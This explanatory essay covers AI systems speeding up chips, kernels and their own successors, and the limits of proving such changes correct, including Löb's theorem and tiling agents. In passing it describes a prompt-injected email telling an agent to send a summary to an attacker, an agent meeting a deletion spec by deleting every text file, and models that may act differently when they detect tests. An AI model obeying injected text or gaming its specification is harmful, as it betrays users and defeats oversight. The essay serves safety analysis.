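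In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, and said that OpenAI's own models had sped up its development. The project reached tape-out in nine months, compared with the two to three years that HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives as typical. HotHardware says the models helped with layout and optimisation. Avcıoğlu's *OpenAI launches first in-house AI chip in partnership with Broadcom* (2026) reports that samples were already running one of OpenAI's coding models in the lab. The project comes close to an AI system helping to design its own hardware, though OpenAI has not separated the models' contribution from that of its own and Broadcom's engineers. All the performance figures in June came from OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) later reported gains over Nvidia's Blackwell chips in efficiency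 and throughput.

Ricursive Intelligence has the most explicit plan for a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips train better AI. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led the work on AlphaChip. Investors valued the company at $4 billion in January 2026, less than two months after its launch. In its launch and funding announcements, the company described this plan but did not present a chip.

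The evidence that AI designs better chips than people do is weaker than the evidence that it writes better GPU kernels. In the best results, AI improves a human design or does one part of the design work, and most of the complete processors it has designed exist only in simulation.

### When agents write the checks

Equivalence checking doesn't help when a change is meant to alter what a circuit does, such as by adding an instruction. The designer then wants to know that everything else stayed the same. In *Will AI mess my RTL?*, Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026) have a language model write assertions about an existing circuit, such as "the buffer never accepts data when it is full". A formal tool tries to prove each assertion, then tries the proved ones again after the circuit is changed. A failure points to the behaviour that changed.

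This gives less assurance than equivalence checking, because a change can alter something that no assertion checks. The assertions also describe whatever the original circuit does, including its bugs. It is also hard to tell when there are enough assertions. For one bit-counting module, the tool could prove only 3 of 59 assertions, yet those three scored 93.9% on a standard measure of coverage.

Xiao and colleagues intended to measure how well language models write security tests for circuits. The AI service accepted 1,857 of 1,860 requests, but only nine of the resulting test plans were valid, mainly because the test software enforced a rule about resetting the circuit that nobody had given the models. Xiao and colleagues decided that they could not draw any conclusions about their prompts from the results.

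Agents also write the tools that check chip designs. *Building an Open-Source Verilog Simulator with AI* (Ahle, 2026) describes how one engineer at Normal Computing used agents to add 580,000 lines of code in 43 days, including a circuit simulator and formal verification tools. If an AI system designs a circuit and also writes the equivalence checker, a bug in the checker could cause it to accept an incorrect circuit, unless the checker outputs a proof that a smaller, trusted program can check.

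### Chips with one model built in

Most AI chips can run many different models. They keep the weights in memory and fetch them repeatedly as the model runs, which takes a large share of the time and energy. A company could instead build the weights of one model into the circuit. This also simplifies the arithmetic. To multiply an input x by a weight of 5, the chip can shift x left two binary places to get 4x and then add x, so it doesn't need a general multiplier.

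The start-up Taalas has made such a chip. In February 2026 it announced hardware with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model built in, and said it produced about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for a single user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest alternative. A much smaller example, the Tiny Tapeout project *Baked-Weights Shakespeare GPT*, stores the weights of a tiny language model in permanent memory on an area of about 0.68 by 0.51 millimetres. A separate processor does some of the model's work, and the chip had not yet been manufactured.

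A fixed model makes a very good specification. Its weights never change, so designers could write down exactly what each part of the circuit should compute and check the parts one at a time with an equivalence checker. For the multiplication by 5, the checker would compare the shift and addition with an ordinary multiplier.

But the proof would only cover the model built into the chip. Taalas stored many of the weights in three bits each to save space, and acknowledged that this made the model's answers somewhat worse. An equivalence proof for such a chip would show that it matches the rounded model, which doesn't always give the same answers as the original.

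## What would "correct" mean for a neural network?

The easiest case is an AI system that writes a faster GPU kernel, or designs a faster chip, for a model whose weights don't change. Even the obvious specification, new(x) = old(x), requires someone to decide first what counts as equal, because computers round numbers as they calculate and most speedups change the rounding.

### The order of addition

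Neural networks compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. Double precision keeps about 16 digits, with this result:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

In ordinary arithmetic both sums equal 1. In the second, the computer has to store −10²⁰ + 1 first. Double-precision numbers of that size are 16,384 apart, so the result rounds back to −10²⁰ and the 1 is lost.

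Each output of a matrix product is a sum, often of thousands of terms. A GPU divides the sum among many threads and then adds their partial results. The fastest way to divide it depends on the chip and the size of the job, so a faster kernel usually adds the terms in a different order, which can change the result because floating-point addition rounds. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) points out that optimised kernels therefore almost never match the original bit for bit.

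Even the original network may give different outputs for the same input. Servers run many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU divides the work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, two parts of the GPU share the sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests join it, one part of the GPU adds all four numbers in order. Rounding can make the two results differ slightly, which can change the token the model picks, and every later token depends on that one.

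Models can answer the same prompt differently even at settings meant to remove randomness. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab concluded that the main reason is varying server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the accuracy of a model with seven billion weights varied by up to nine percentage points with the batch size and the number and type of GPUs.

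So old(x) may have more than one value. Engineers who want a proof have to choose whether the new version must produce the same bits, the same result in exact arithmetic, or a result within a proved distance of the original's.

### Requiring the same bits

Bit-for-bit equality is the strictest choice, and the only one that makes new(x) = old(x) literally true. It still allows some speedups, such as having a kernel fetch its data earlier, which doesn't change the order of the additions.

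Yang and colleagues built a checker that reads the compiled code of two kernels and determines how each groups its additions. If the groupings match, the kernels return the same bits for every input. The checker sometimes reports a difference between kernels that agree, but it is designed never to pass a pair that differs. A program searching for a faster kernel can use it to consider only kernels whose output matches the original's exactly.

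Kernels whose results don't depend on the batch are slower, though estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives an overhead of about 34% in the serving system SGLang. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% in the throughput of Llama 3 models, and Zhao and colleagues report up to 74% in their own tests.

Zhao and colleagues' CoRun system avoids much of this by keeping the fast kernels and padding each batch to a fixed size while the model generates text. In one test, a step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-independent ones and 32.6 with CoRun. But its guarantee holds only while the hardware and kernels stay the same, and a system that speeds itself up changes them.

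The penalty doesn't seem inherent. When Yang and colleagues made the Triton compiler use one fixed order of addition, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of their speed without that constraint.

### Comparing kernels as if nothing rounded

A more permissive definition treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, which have unlimited precision. This allows much bigger speedups. Suppose a program multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, and then multiplies the result by a vector v. That takes about a billion multiplications. Computing Bv first and then A(Bv) takes two million. The two answers are equal over the real numbers, but their floating-point bits will usually differ.

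Volta, the tool that Driscoll and colleagues built, checks this kind of equality for GPU kernels. Like CryptOpt's checker, it runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers, then tries to prove that the resulting formulas are equal. One of its successes is FlashAttention, a widely used way of speeding up attention. Part of attention turns a list of scores into proportions. For two scores, x and y, the plain method computes

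eˣ ÷ (eˣ + eʸ)

whereas FlashAttention subtracts the larger score, m, from both:

eˣ⁻ᵐ ÷ (eˣ⁻ᵐ + eʸ⁻ᵐ)

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by eᵐ gives the first, so the two are equal. Volta also verified a kernel that was written by a language model and ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version. Each proof applies only to particular input sizes, and Volta works only on kernels with a fairly regular structure.

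Checks like this find many bugs that tests miss. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) examined 6,988 kernels from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, all of which had passed KernelBench's tests. They found bugs in 600 and proved 1,646 correct for every output, but did neither for the other two-thirds or so. One faulty kernel added up only half of a column. The numbers in the tests were nearly always negative enough that the next step turned both the half sum and the full sum into almost zero. In 400,000 sampled outputs, the error never exceeded 0.0005, and the tests allowed errors of up to 0.01.

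Vu and Tan (2026), in *Racer*, did the same for 2,408 kernels from production libraries. They found 82 bugs, six of them hidden by the tests' allowance for rounding. In one case, a kernel stored r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε a very small constant, and later had to recover v from r. Since 1/r² is v + ε, it should have subtracted ε, but it added ε and got v + 2ε. A test can't reliably distinguish this from a rounding error, however large or small its allowance for rounding, but the formulas are plainly different.

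Their tool, Racer, proved 1,698 of the kernels equivalent to a reference at the sizes checked, and couldn't run 499. A language model drafted some of the references under the researchers' direction, so those references are part of the trusted base.

The weakness of this choice is that rounding can matter a great deal. With x = 100 and y = 0 in single precision, the 32-bit format, the plain method has to compute e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for the format, so it divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value. FlashAttention returns 1, which is correct to the last digit. Equality works in both directions, so a checker that accepts FlashAttention as a replacement for the plain method would also accept the reverse. Volta also ignores conversions between wide and narrow number formats, so a kernel could lose precision and still pass.

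In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) had agents prove kernels correct in Lean using actual 32-bit arithmetic. Libraries compute functions such as eˣ in slightly different ways, so the proofs treat eˣ as an unknown function and assume that both programs use the same one. The agents therefore can't use the rule eᵃ × eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ, which FlashAttention depends on but which isn't exactly true in floating point. The 30 tasks were basic building blocks of neural networks, and Browne and colleagues weren't trying to produce fast kernels.

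### Proving a bound on the error

The remaining choice is to allow rounding differences but prove a limit on their size. Each floating-point operation has a relative error of at most u, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁶ in double. If a program adds n numbers in any order, its total error is at most roughly

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

For 4,096 positive numbers in single precision, this bound guarantees that the computed sum is within about 0.025% of the right answer, which would satisfy most engineers. The numbers 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 1 add up to 1, but in double precision the bound guarantees only that the computed sum is within about 44,000 of that.

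A bound on a whole model's rounding error could prove that rounding doesn't change which token scores highest. This would hold if no token's score could be off by more than 0.01 and the highest-scoring token led by more than 0.02. But the bounds grow with each layer, because each layer's bound has to allow for the worst-case error from the layer before. *TAO* (2025) computes bounds for single operations and describes carrying them through a deep network as impractical.

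For now, most engineers who want a proof about a fast kernel will probably use real-number equality and measure the rounding error. Bit-for-bit equality is worth its drawbacks when earlier test results must remain exactly valid.

### Changes that alter the function

Many of the most popular ways to speed up a model change its answers by design. One is storing the weights with fewer bits. Suppose a layer adds up 4,096 products of a weight and an input, and every input has size 1. Rounding each weight to the nearest 0.01 changes it by at most 0.005, so the sum changes by at most 4,096 × 0.005, or about 20. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, the typical change is only about 0.2. An engineer can prove the limit of 20, but it is too large to be useful. The method works in practice because the typical change is about 0.2, but that estimate relies on an assumption about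 averages that isn't true for every input.

Pruning removes weights or whole neurons, occasionally without changing the network's outputs. For example, many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. If the input to such a neuron is x − 2, and x always lies between 0 and 1, the neuron always outputs zero, and a verifier can prove that removing it is safe. Usually, though, engineers remove weights that seem unimportant, then test the result.

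Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model's layers and weights need not correspond to anything in the large model, so there is no equivalent of the step-by-step relation that Leroy used to prove register allocation correct. The same is true of a new architecture trained on the same data. To prove that two such models agree, someone would have to compare them as wholes over every possible prompt. Developers instead compare their benchmark scores, but two models can both score 80% and get different questions wrong.

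### What verifiers can prove about a network

Researchers have spent years proving properties of individual neural networks. The usual property is robustness, meaning that the network's label for a photograph stays the same if the photograph changes by no more than a small amount. Robustness can be specified without a formal definition of, say, a cat, because the proof covers only images very close to a photograph that somebody has already labelled.

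A simple way to do this is to calculate with ranges. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons each copy it, and the output is the first copy minus the second. The output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only ranges uses 0.4 to 0.6 for each copy, so it calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the output. Better verifiers also track that both copies came from x, so the two cancel. They still have to approximate elsewhere, and in a deep network the approximations accumulate.

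In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to verify properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons. One property was roughly that if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong turn to the right. Newer verifiers can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but generally only for very small changes to the image. Statistical methods work on larger classifiers, but their guarantees hold only with high probability and apply to a version of the classifier that averages its answers over many noisy copies of the image.

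Proofs about language models have been much more modest. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) trained tiny, one-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. That task has an exact specification, and understanding how the networks worked inside made the proofs easier to shorten. Models with billions of weights that answer open-ended questions are far beyond these methods.

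Rounding is a problem for neural networks too. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers used rounding errors to break robustness guarantees proved over the real numbers. TorchLean is a Lean library that lets a user define a network once and interpret it with real numbers, 32-bit numbers or ranges. This reduces the risk of running a network that differs slightly from the one in the proof. However, its GPU kernels are unverified, and George and colleagues explicitly assume that they work correctly.

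### The trained successor

There is no accepted formal definition of "at least as capable and as safe" for a newly trained successor. It is easier to define a comparison on average than on every input. Developers could choose a set of tasks and a way to score them, then require the new model's expected score to be no lower than the old model's. But what this guarantees would depend entirely on the tasks and the scoring.

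Developers therefore estimate failure rates by testing. If a successor passes 10,000 independent safety tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, that still allows about 300,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the tests and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

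Even retraining the same model on the same data gives little to prove. Yang and colleagues note that two training runs that differ only in tiny numerical effects can produce meaningfully different models, and that a retrained model may get individual examples wrong that the earlier version got right.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and fourteen others proposed a way round this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They would not try to prove much about the network itself. People would write a world model, which describes how actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the outcomes to avoid. A verifier would then have to establish a statement such as this before the AI could act:

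according to the world model, the probability that this plan violates the specification is at most p.

In the strictest version, the AI has to supply a proof with its plan, and a proof checker rejects the plan if the proof fails. This means nobody has to trust the AI, just as with an unproved optimiser.

The strongest argument for this approach is that it still works when developers replace the AI. Even if nobody understands the successor, the same world model, specification and checker would determine what it may do, so developers would never need to define "at least as safe" for a network. The work of writing proofs used to be an obvious objection, but that objection is weaker now that agents can write hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean in a few weeks.

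Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* applies the idea to software agents. In its example, an agent summarises a user's email, and one message contains hidden instructions to send the summary to an attacker. The agent must write its whole plan before it reads any mail, and a checker rejects any plan in which text from the inbox could reach an address outside the company. This needs only a very small world model, which lists the agent's tools and what each one does.

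The British research agency ARIA has funded the larger vision through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up. By early 2026 Nora Ammann, another co-author of the paper, had taken over as programme director. By then, some supporters had also turned to smaller goals, such as using proofs to secure the software around an AI system. One project runs a minimal program for language models on seL4, an operating-system core with a machine-checked correctness proof. This work is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the model's answers are safe.

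### Why the open world resists proof

A proof about the world is a proof about a model of the world, and that model can be incomplete. SafeJIT's model of a processor left something out, even though processors have manuals that describe their behavior.

The specification for an AI that answers medical questions might be that its advice must never cause a death. Whether an answer is safe depends on what the patient does next, what else they are taking, and whether they told the truth. The world model would have to predict all of this, and also cover people who ask harmless-looking questions for harmful reasons and would change their approach once they learned what the checker allows.

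Admitting uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because the checker may then block nearly everything useful. Suppose the specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of death, and the world model includes a one-in-a-thousand chance that the patient has forgotten to mention a fatal allergy to the recommended drug. The checker will reject the advice. Adding the assumption that patients always mention their allergies would let the proof succeed, but it wouldn't make the patient any safer.

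Specifications can also go wrong in much simpler settings. Meijer imagines asking an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and specifying that neither file exists afterwards. The agent deletes every text file in the folder, which is a shorter plan and meets the specification. Requiring that all other files remain rules out this plan. That repair is easy because a file system has a complete list of files, but no one can list everything in the world that a plan should leave alone.

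Supporters can reply that they would start with engineered systems that have good models, such as power grids, and that a conservative model is acceptable if the AI is still useful. This seems right for an AI that can act only through a few well-defined tools. It doesn't help much with an AI that talks freely to millions of people, because we lack a trustworthy world model for that setting and faster theorem proving doesn't produce one.

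### Keeping the faults

If a faster version is provably the same as the old one, it has the same faults. For example, Yang and colleagues reconstructed the arithmetic of cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source library of matrix routines. Their version matches it bit for bit, except where cuBLAS has a bug. They would have had to copy the bug to prove that the two were identical.

A faster language model proved equal to the original would keep its factual errors, its biases, and any backdoor trained into it, and attackers could keep using the prompts that get around its safety training. Earlier safety tests would also remain valid, so nobody would have to repeat them after each speedup. If the proof covers only real-number arithmetic, these conclusions hold only approximately, because a rounding difference can still change a token when two are nearly tied.

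The definition of equality matters even more when the program being sped up trains models. A bit-for-bit proof guarantees the same trained model, but a real-number proof doesn't, because training can amplify tiny rounding differences into a different model with its own faults.

### When the same function does different things

The equation new(x) = old(x) compares the two versions' answers to the same input. But a faster agent will often receive different inputs from a slower one, because the world changes while it works. It may read a web page before someone corrects an error in it, or open a shared file before a colleague edits it. The new version can therefore satisfy the equation for every input and still act differently from the old version on the same task.

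Speed also determines how much a system does before anyone stops it. GPT-6 Astra had 24 hours to improve CompCert, and the same model running twice as fast could have tried roughly twice as many changes.

A faster agent can do harm more often and be harder to oversee, even if a sound proof shows that its function is unchanged. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions an hour, and one action in 10,000 does serious harm. It then does serious harm once every 100 hours, and a person who can review 50 actions an hour sees half of what it does. If the agent becomes 20 times as fast, it does serious harm every five hours, and the reviewer sees 2.5% of its actions.

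A specification can limit how fast an agent acts, for example to 100 actions an hour, and ordinary software can enforce the limit. A faster version of the agent could then use its extra speed only to think longer before each action. But thinking longer may lead it to choose different actions, so even this limit doesn't guarantee that it will behave as the slower version did.

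## Can a system trust its own proof about its successor?

Suppose an AI system can prove that its next version meets a specification people have settled on. If the system also decides which versions to install, it is relying on its own proofs, and mathematical logic limits what it can prove about those proofs, however intelligent it is. How much this limit matters depends on who checks the proofs.

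### Hutter's search for a faster program

The algorithm that Omohundro cited as theoretical support for his plans finds faster programs by searching for proofs. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts with an existing program and an input x, and divides the computer's time between three jobs:

- 10% goes on listing every possible proof in some formal system. The algorithm keeps a proof if its last line states that some program p computes the same function as the old one and takes at most t(x) steps.
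- 10% goes on calculating these time limits for the current input, to find the program with the lowest one.
- 80% goes on running the best program found so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time with whichever program is then the best, until one finishes.

Let p be any program that provably does the same job as the old one within a provable time limit t. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

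5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

steps. The constants c and d depend on p but not on x. If calculating t(x) is quick, as it usually is, the first term dominates for large enough inputs, and the algorithm is at most five times slower than p. Nobody has to know p or its proof in advance.

But c is very large. If the proof about p is L bits long, c is about 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹, times a factor that grows with L². For a 200-bit proof, which is only 25 characters of text, c is about 10⁶² even without that factor. A machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 4 × 10³⁶ years to perform that many. Leroy's proof about CompCert is far longer than 25 characters, filling most of 42,000 lines.

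Hutter points out that the algorithm could save its place in the list of proofs and so do this search only once, but even one search would take far too long. It takes so long because the algorithm tries proofs blindly, in order of length. He suggested that better theorem provers could shorten the search, and the AI agents that rebuilt CompCert in Lean did find long proofs without listing all the shorter ones. A system that searched as they did might miss the proof it needed, so it would lose the guarantee of coming within a factor of five, but any speedup it did prove would be just as safe.

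Peter van Emde Boas noticed that although the algorithm runs only programs that come with proofs, the formal system can't prove that the algorithm itself is correct. If the system were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that a program that always returns 0 does the same job as the old one, and the algorithm might run that program. So a proof that the algorithm always gives the right answer would also show that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

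### A machine that can rewrite its own proof searcher

In Hutter's algorithm, the part that searches for proofs never changes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design that can rewrite every part of its software, including the proof searcher. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which gives the score the system tries to maximise.

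The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

carrying out this rewrite at time t leads to higher expected utility than continuing with the present software.

The machine carries out a rewrite when it finds a proof that switching is better than continuing with its present software. Continuing includes searching further and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck with a rewrite that only looks good in the short term. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent.

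The machine doesn't always have to calculate the utilities. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worthwhile, if the change takes a negligible part of its lifetime. It could also replace its utility function, but only if it proved that the replacement was better according to the current one.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system named after it, drops the proof requirement. It changes the code of an AI coding agent and tests each new version on programming tasks. This is practical but guarantees much less than a proof would.

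People often asked Schmidhuber what would stop a later rewrite from doing harm. He replied that the machine makes the first rewrite only after proving that it is useful given all its consequences, including every later rewrite it leads to. A faster proof searcher, for example, is useful only if the rewrites it finds are good. Those rewrites haven't been found yet, so the machine can rely only on the fact that each will come with a proof. It therefore has to infer "this rewrite is good" from "there is a proof that this rewrite is good".

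The problem doesn't arise if the rewrite ends all further rewriting. In some dull environments the machine does best by repeating one rewarding action forever, and Schmidhuber says it may then delete its proof searcher. A machine that is supposed to keep improving has to keep its proof searcher.

### Löb's theorem

People who trust a formal theory T accept that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can almost never prove this about itself, even one statement at a time.

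Write Prov(P) for the statement "T proves P". T can express this because proofs are strings of symbols, and arithmetic can represent strings as numbers. Löb's theorem is as follows:

if T proves "if Prov(P), then P", then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P, and then the assurance adds nothing. The theorem applies to any theory that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list.

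The proof uses a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel showed how to construct such self-referential sentences, using much the same trick that lets a program print its own source code. Suppose T proves "if Prov(P), then P".

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does, because checking a proof is a calculation. L amounts to "if T proves L, then P", so T can put the two together and prove P. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so T proves "if Prov(L), then Prov(P)".
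2. Combining this with what we supposed, T proves "if Prov(L), then P".
3. But that is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T can check that proof, so T proves Prov(L).
5. From steps 2 and 4, T proves P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then "if Prov(P), then P" means that T never proves 0 = 1, so T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

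### Why an agent can't approve its own twin

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied Löb's theorem to machines that build other machines. A tiling agent would approve building an agent very like itself, which would approve building another, and so on.

Take an agent, M₁, that performs an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. M₁ considers building M₂, which is faster but follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Building M₂ is also an action, so M₁ must first prove it safe, which means proving that everything M₂ will do is safe. M₁ might reason as follows:

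1. M₂ performs an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b is safe.
2. So if M₂ performs b, then T proves that b is safe.
3. Therefore b is safe.

M₁ can establish the first two steps by examining M₂'s code. The last step needs the general principle "for every action b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". If T proved this principle, Löb's theorem would apply to each action, and T would prove that every action is safe, including destructive ones. So unless T is useless as a guide to safety, M₁ can't take the last step.

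M₁ could still approve M₂ by proving separately that each action M₂ might choose is safe. But then M₁ would have to do M₂'s reasoning in advance, and there would be little reason to build M₂.

A milder version of the problem arises when the new machine only proves theorems. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can prove that A is provable, and can prove in advance what the result of checking the proof will be. But it still can't conclude that A is true without fetching the proof and checking every line.

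Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources to write and check proofs. The limited time and memory of real machines therefore don't necessarily exempt them from the theorem.

### Ways round the obstacle

A simple solution is to give each agent a slightly weaker theory than its builder's. Let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom saying that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. But each successor has one fewer axiom, and an agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor at all, so the system can't keep improving itself indefinitely.

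Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to make the series endless without letting any agent's theory fall below a set strength. Weaver calls their constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". His own construction is just as strange. Each agent has a number that is one more than its successor's, as in a countdown, but the theory never gives any of these numbers a definite value. Any finite part of the countdown is consistent, because it could always have started from a larger number, so the whole countdown is consistent too. He suggests thinking of the first number as very large and unspecified.

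That construction relies on Weaver's notion of assertibility. Roughly, a statement is assertible if there is a perfect justification for it. In his theory, every true statement is assertible, but one can't in general infer A from "A is assertible". This restriction lets the theory prove that all its own theorems are assertible without running into Löb's theorem. The designers then add a rule that whenever A would permit an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. The rule solves the problem of the assistant, but it does so because people have taken the step from "assertible" to "good enough to act on", which can't be made within the theory.

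Other researchers change the kind of reasoning the system uses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, widely used in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about itself. It proposes two replacements. Dan Willard constructed theories that can prove their own consistency, but they are too weak to prove that every pair of numbers has a product, which makes them awkward for reasoning about computers.

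Another way around the problem is to use probabilities. As Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013, an agent might be 99.9% confident that whatever T proves is true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to that level of confidence. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties in their successors. Reasoning this way is probably closer to how a real AI system would decide whether to trust another one. But a high probability isn't a proof, and the risk accumulates over successive versions. If each version has an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, a series of 1,000 versions has about a 63% chance of containing at least one.

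### Fixing the proof system in advance

Chlipala, who proposed the self-compiling compiler as a test bed, suggested a simpler approach when a reader asked about Löb's theorem. People would choose one formal system and its proof checker at the start. Every new version would need a proof in that system, and the same checker would examine each proof. Nobody would have to invent a new formal system or prove one consistent.

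This works because the statement to prove about a new compiler, semantic preservation, is about programs, not about proofs or whether T is reliable, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. The people who chose T believe a proof once they have used the checker to confirm it is valid, so the compiler doesn't need to believe its own proofs.

Weaver had similarly suggested in 2013 letting the second agent think but never act. He wrote that for a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

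Chlipala would also accept a proof that a proof exists, which could help if the full proof were too long to write out. But the system generally can't use T to derive "this compiler is correct" from "T proves that this compiler is correct". People would have to add a rule that lets the system install the compiler anyway. The rule is reasonable for anyone who trusts T, but it is an extra assumption.

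Suppose next that each version installs its own successor, with no person involved. The specification can cover this too. A version M meets it if

M compiles every program correctly, and it installs a new version N only after the fixed checker accepts a proof that N meets the same specification.

Proving this about M is ordinary program verification. It requires showing that M's compiler is correct and that M's code can't install anything without first running the checker. Each version can do the same for the next, so the process can continue as long as the system keeps finding speedups and proofs.

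T can't prove in advance that all the later versions will be correct. It can prove that version 1,000, if there ever is one, will have an accepted proof of its correctness. People who trust T will conclude that version 1,000 will be correct, but T can't prove that in general.

Weaver describes a case that shows how wide the gap can be between proving that statements are provable and proving that they are true. Let A(n) be the statement "the number n does not represent a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that every A(n) is provable, because if n doesn't represent such a proof, a calculation confirms it, and if n does, then T is inconsistent and proves everything. But if T is consistent, it can't prove that A(n) is true for every n, because that would be a proof of its own consistency.

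The obstacle therefore returns only for certain kinds of successor.

| What the successor does | What someone must prove in T | Does Löb's or Gödel's theorem prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same job faster | new(x) = old(x) for every x | No |
| Replaces the checker with a faster one that accepts the same proofs | The two checkers agree on every input | No |
| Replaces the checker with one that accepts larger steps | If the new checker accepts a formula, a proof that the old one would accept exists | No |
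| Installs later versions after running the fixed checker | Its code never skips the check | No |
| Installs later versions, all of which must be shown correct in advance | Whatever T proves about them is true | Yes |
| Adopts a theory that can prove T consistent | The new theory is consistent | Yes |

A system that never changes its theory must reject any speedup whose proof needs stronger axioms. For compilers and circuits this is probably a small loss, since existing proof systems can already verify the CompCert compiler and whole processors.

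An agent that acts in the world is a harder case. M₁ could make sure M₂ sends every plan to the fixed checker, as in the proposals for guaranteed safe AI, and Löb's theorem wouldn't prevent M₁ from proving that M₂ does this. But the guarantee would depend on a trustworthy model of the world, and M₂ would have to wait for the checker before every action. If M₂ skipped the checker and used its own judgement, M₁ would need some other reason to trust that judgement.

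### A theorem prover that verified stronger versions of itself

Milawa is a theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker with more powerful ones. Jared Davis developed it for his 2009 dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*. Milawa begins with a checker called Level 1, which accepts only the most basic steps of reasoning. Davis kept Level 1 simple enough that people can review it and convince themselves that it accepts only true theorems.

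Proofs made of such small steps are extremely long, so Level 2 can treat some common patterns of reasoning as a single step. Before Milawa starts using Level 2, Level 1 has to check a proof that Level 2 is sound. Level 2 then checks a proof that Level 3 is sound, and so on up to Level 11, which accepts the high-level commands that people use to find proofs.

*A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* (Myreen and Davis, 2011) reports that the original checker had about 800 lines and the full theorem prover about 100,000. The proofs connecting them contained 13,000 theorems and took up 8 gigabytes.

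Moore, in *Milawa*, states precisely what Davis proved:

if the theorem prover claims to have proved a formula, then there is a proof of that formula that the original checker would accept, given enough time and memory.

This is the kind of statement in the table's third row. It compares two checkers without asserting that the formulas they accept are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the original checker from accepting a proof of it. Milawa never has to write out the long proof, because a proof that one exists is enough. But Milawa needs a rule that lets it switch to a new checker after such a proof, and Davis built this rule in at the start.

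Milawa shows that a system can repeatedly replace the program that checks its proofs and stay as trustworthy as it was at the start. The later versions are stronger only in that they need shorter proofs. Level 1 could in principle have accepted a proof of anything that Level 11 proves. Davis designed all the levels himself, so Milawa didn't invent its own improvements.

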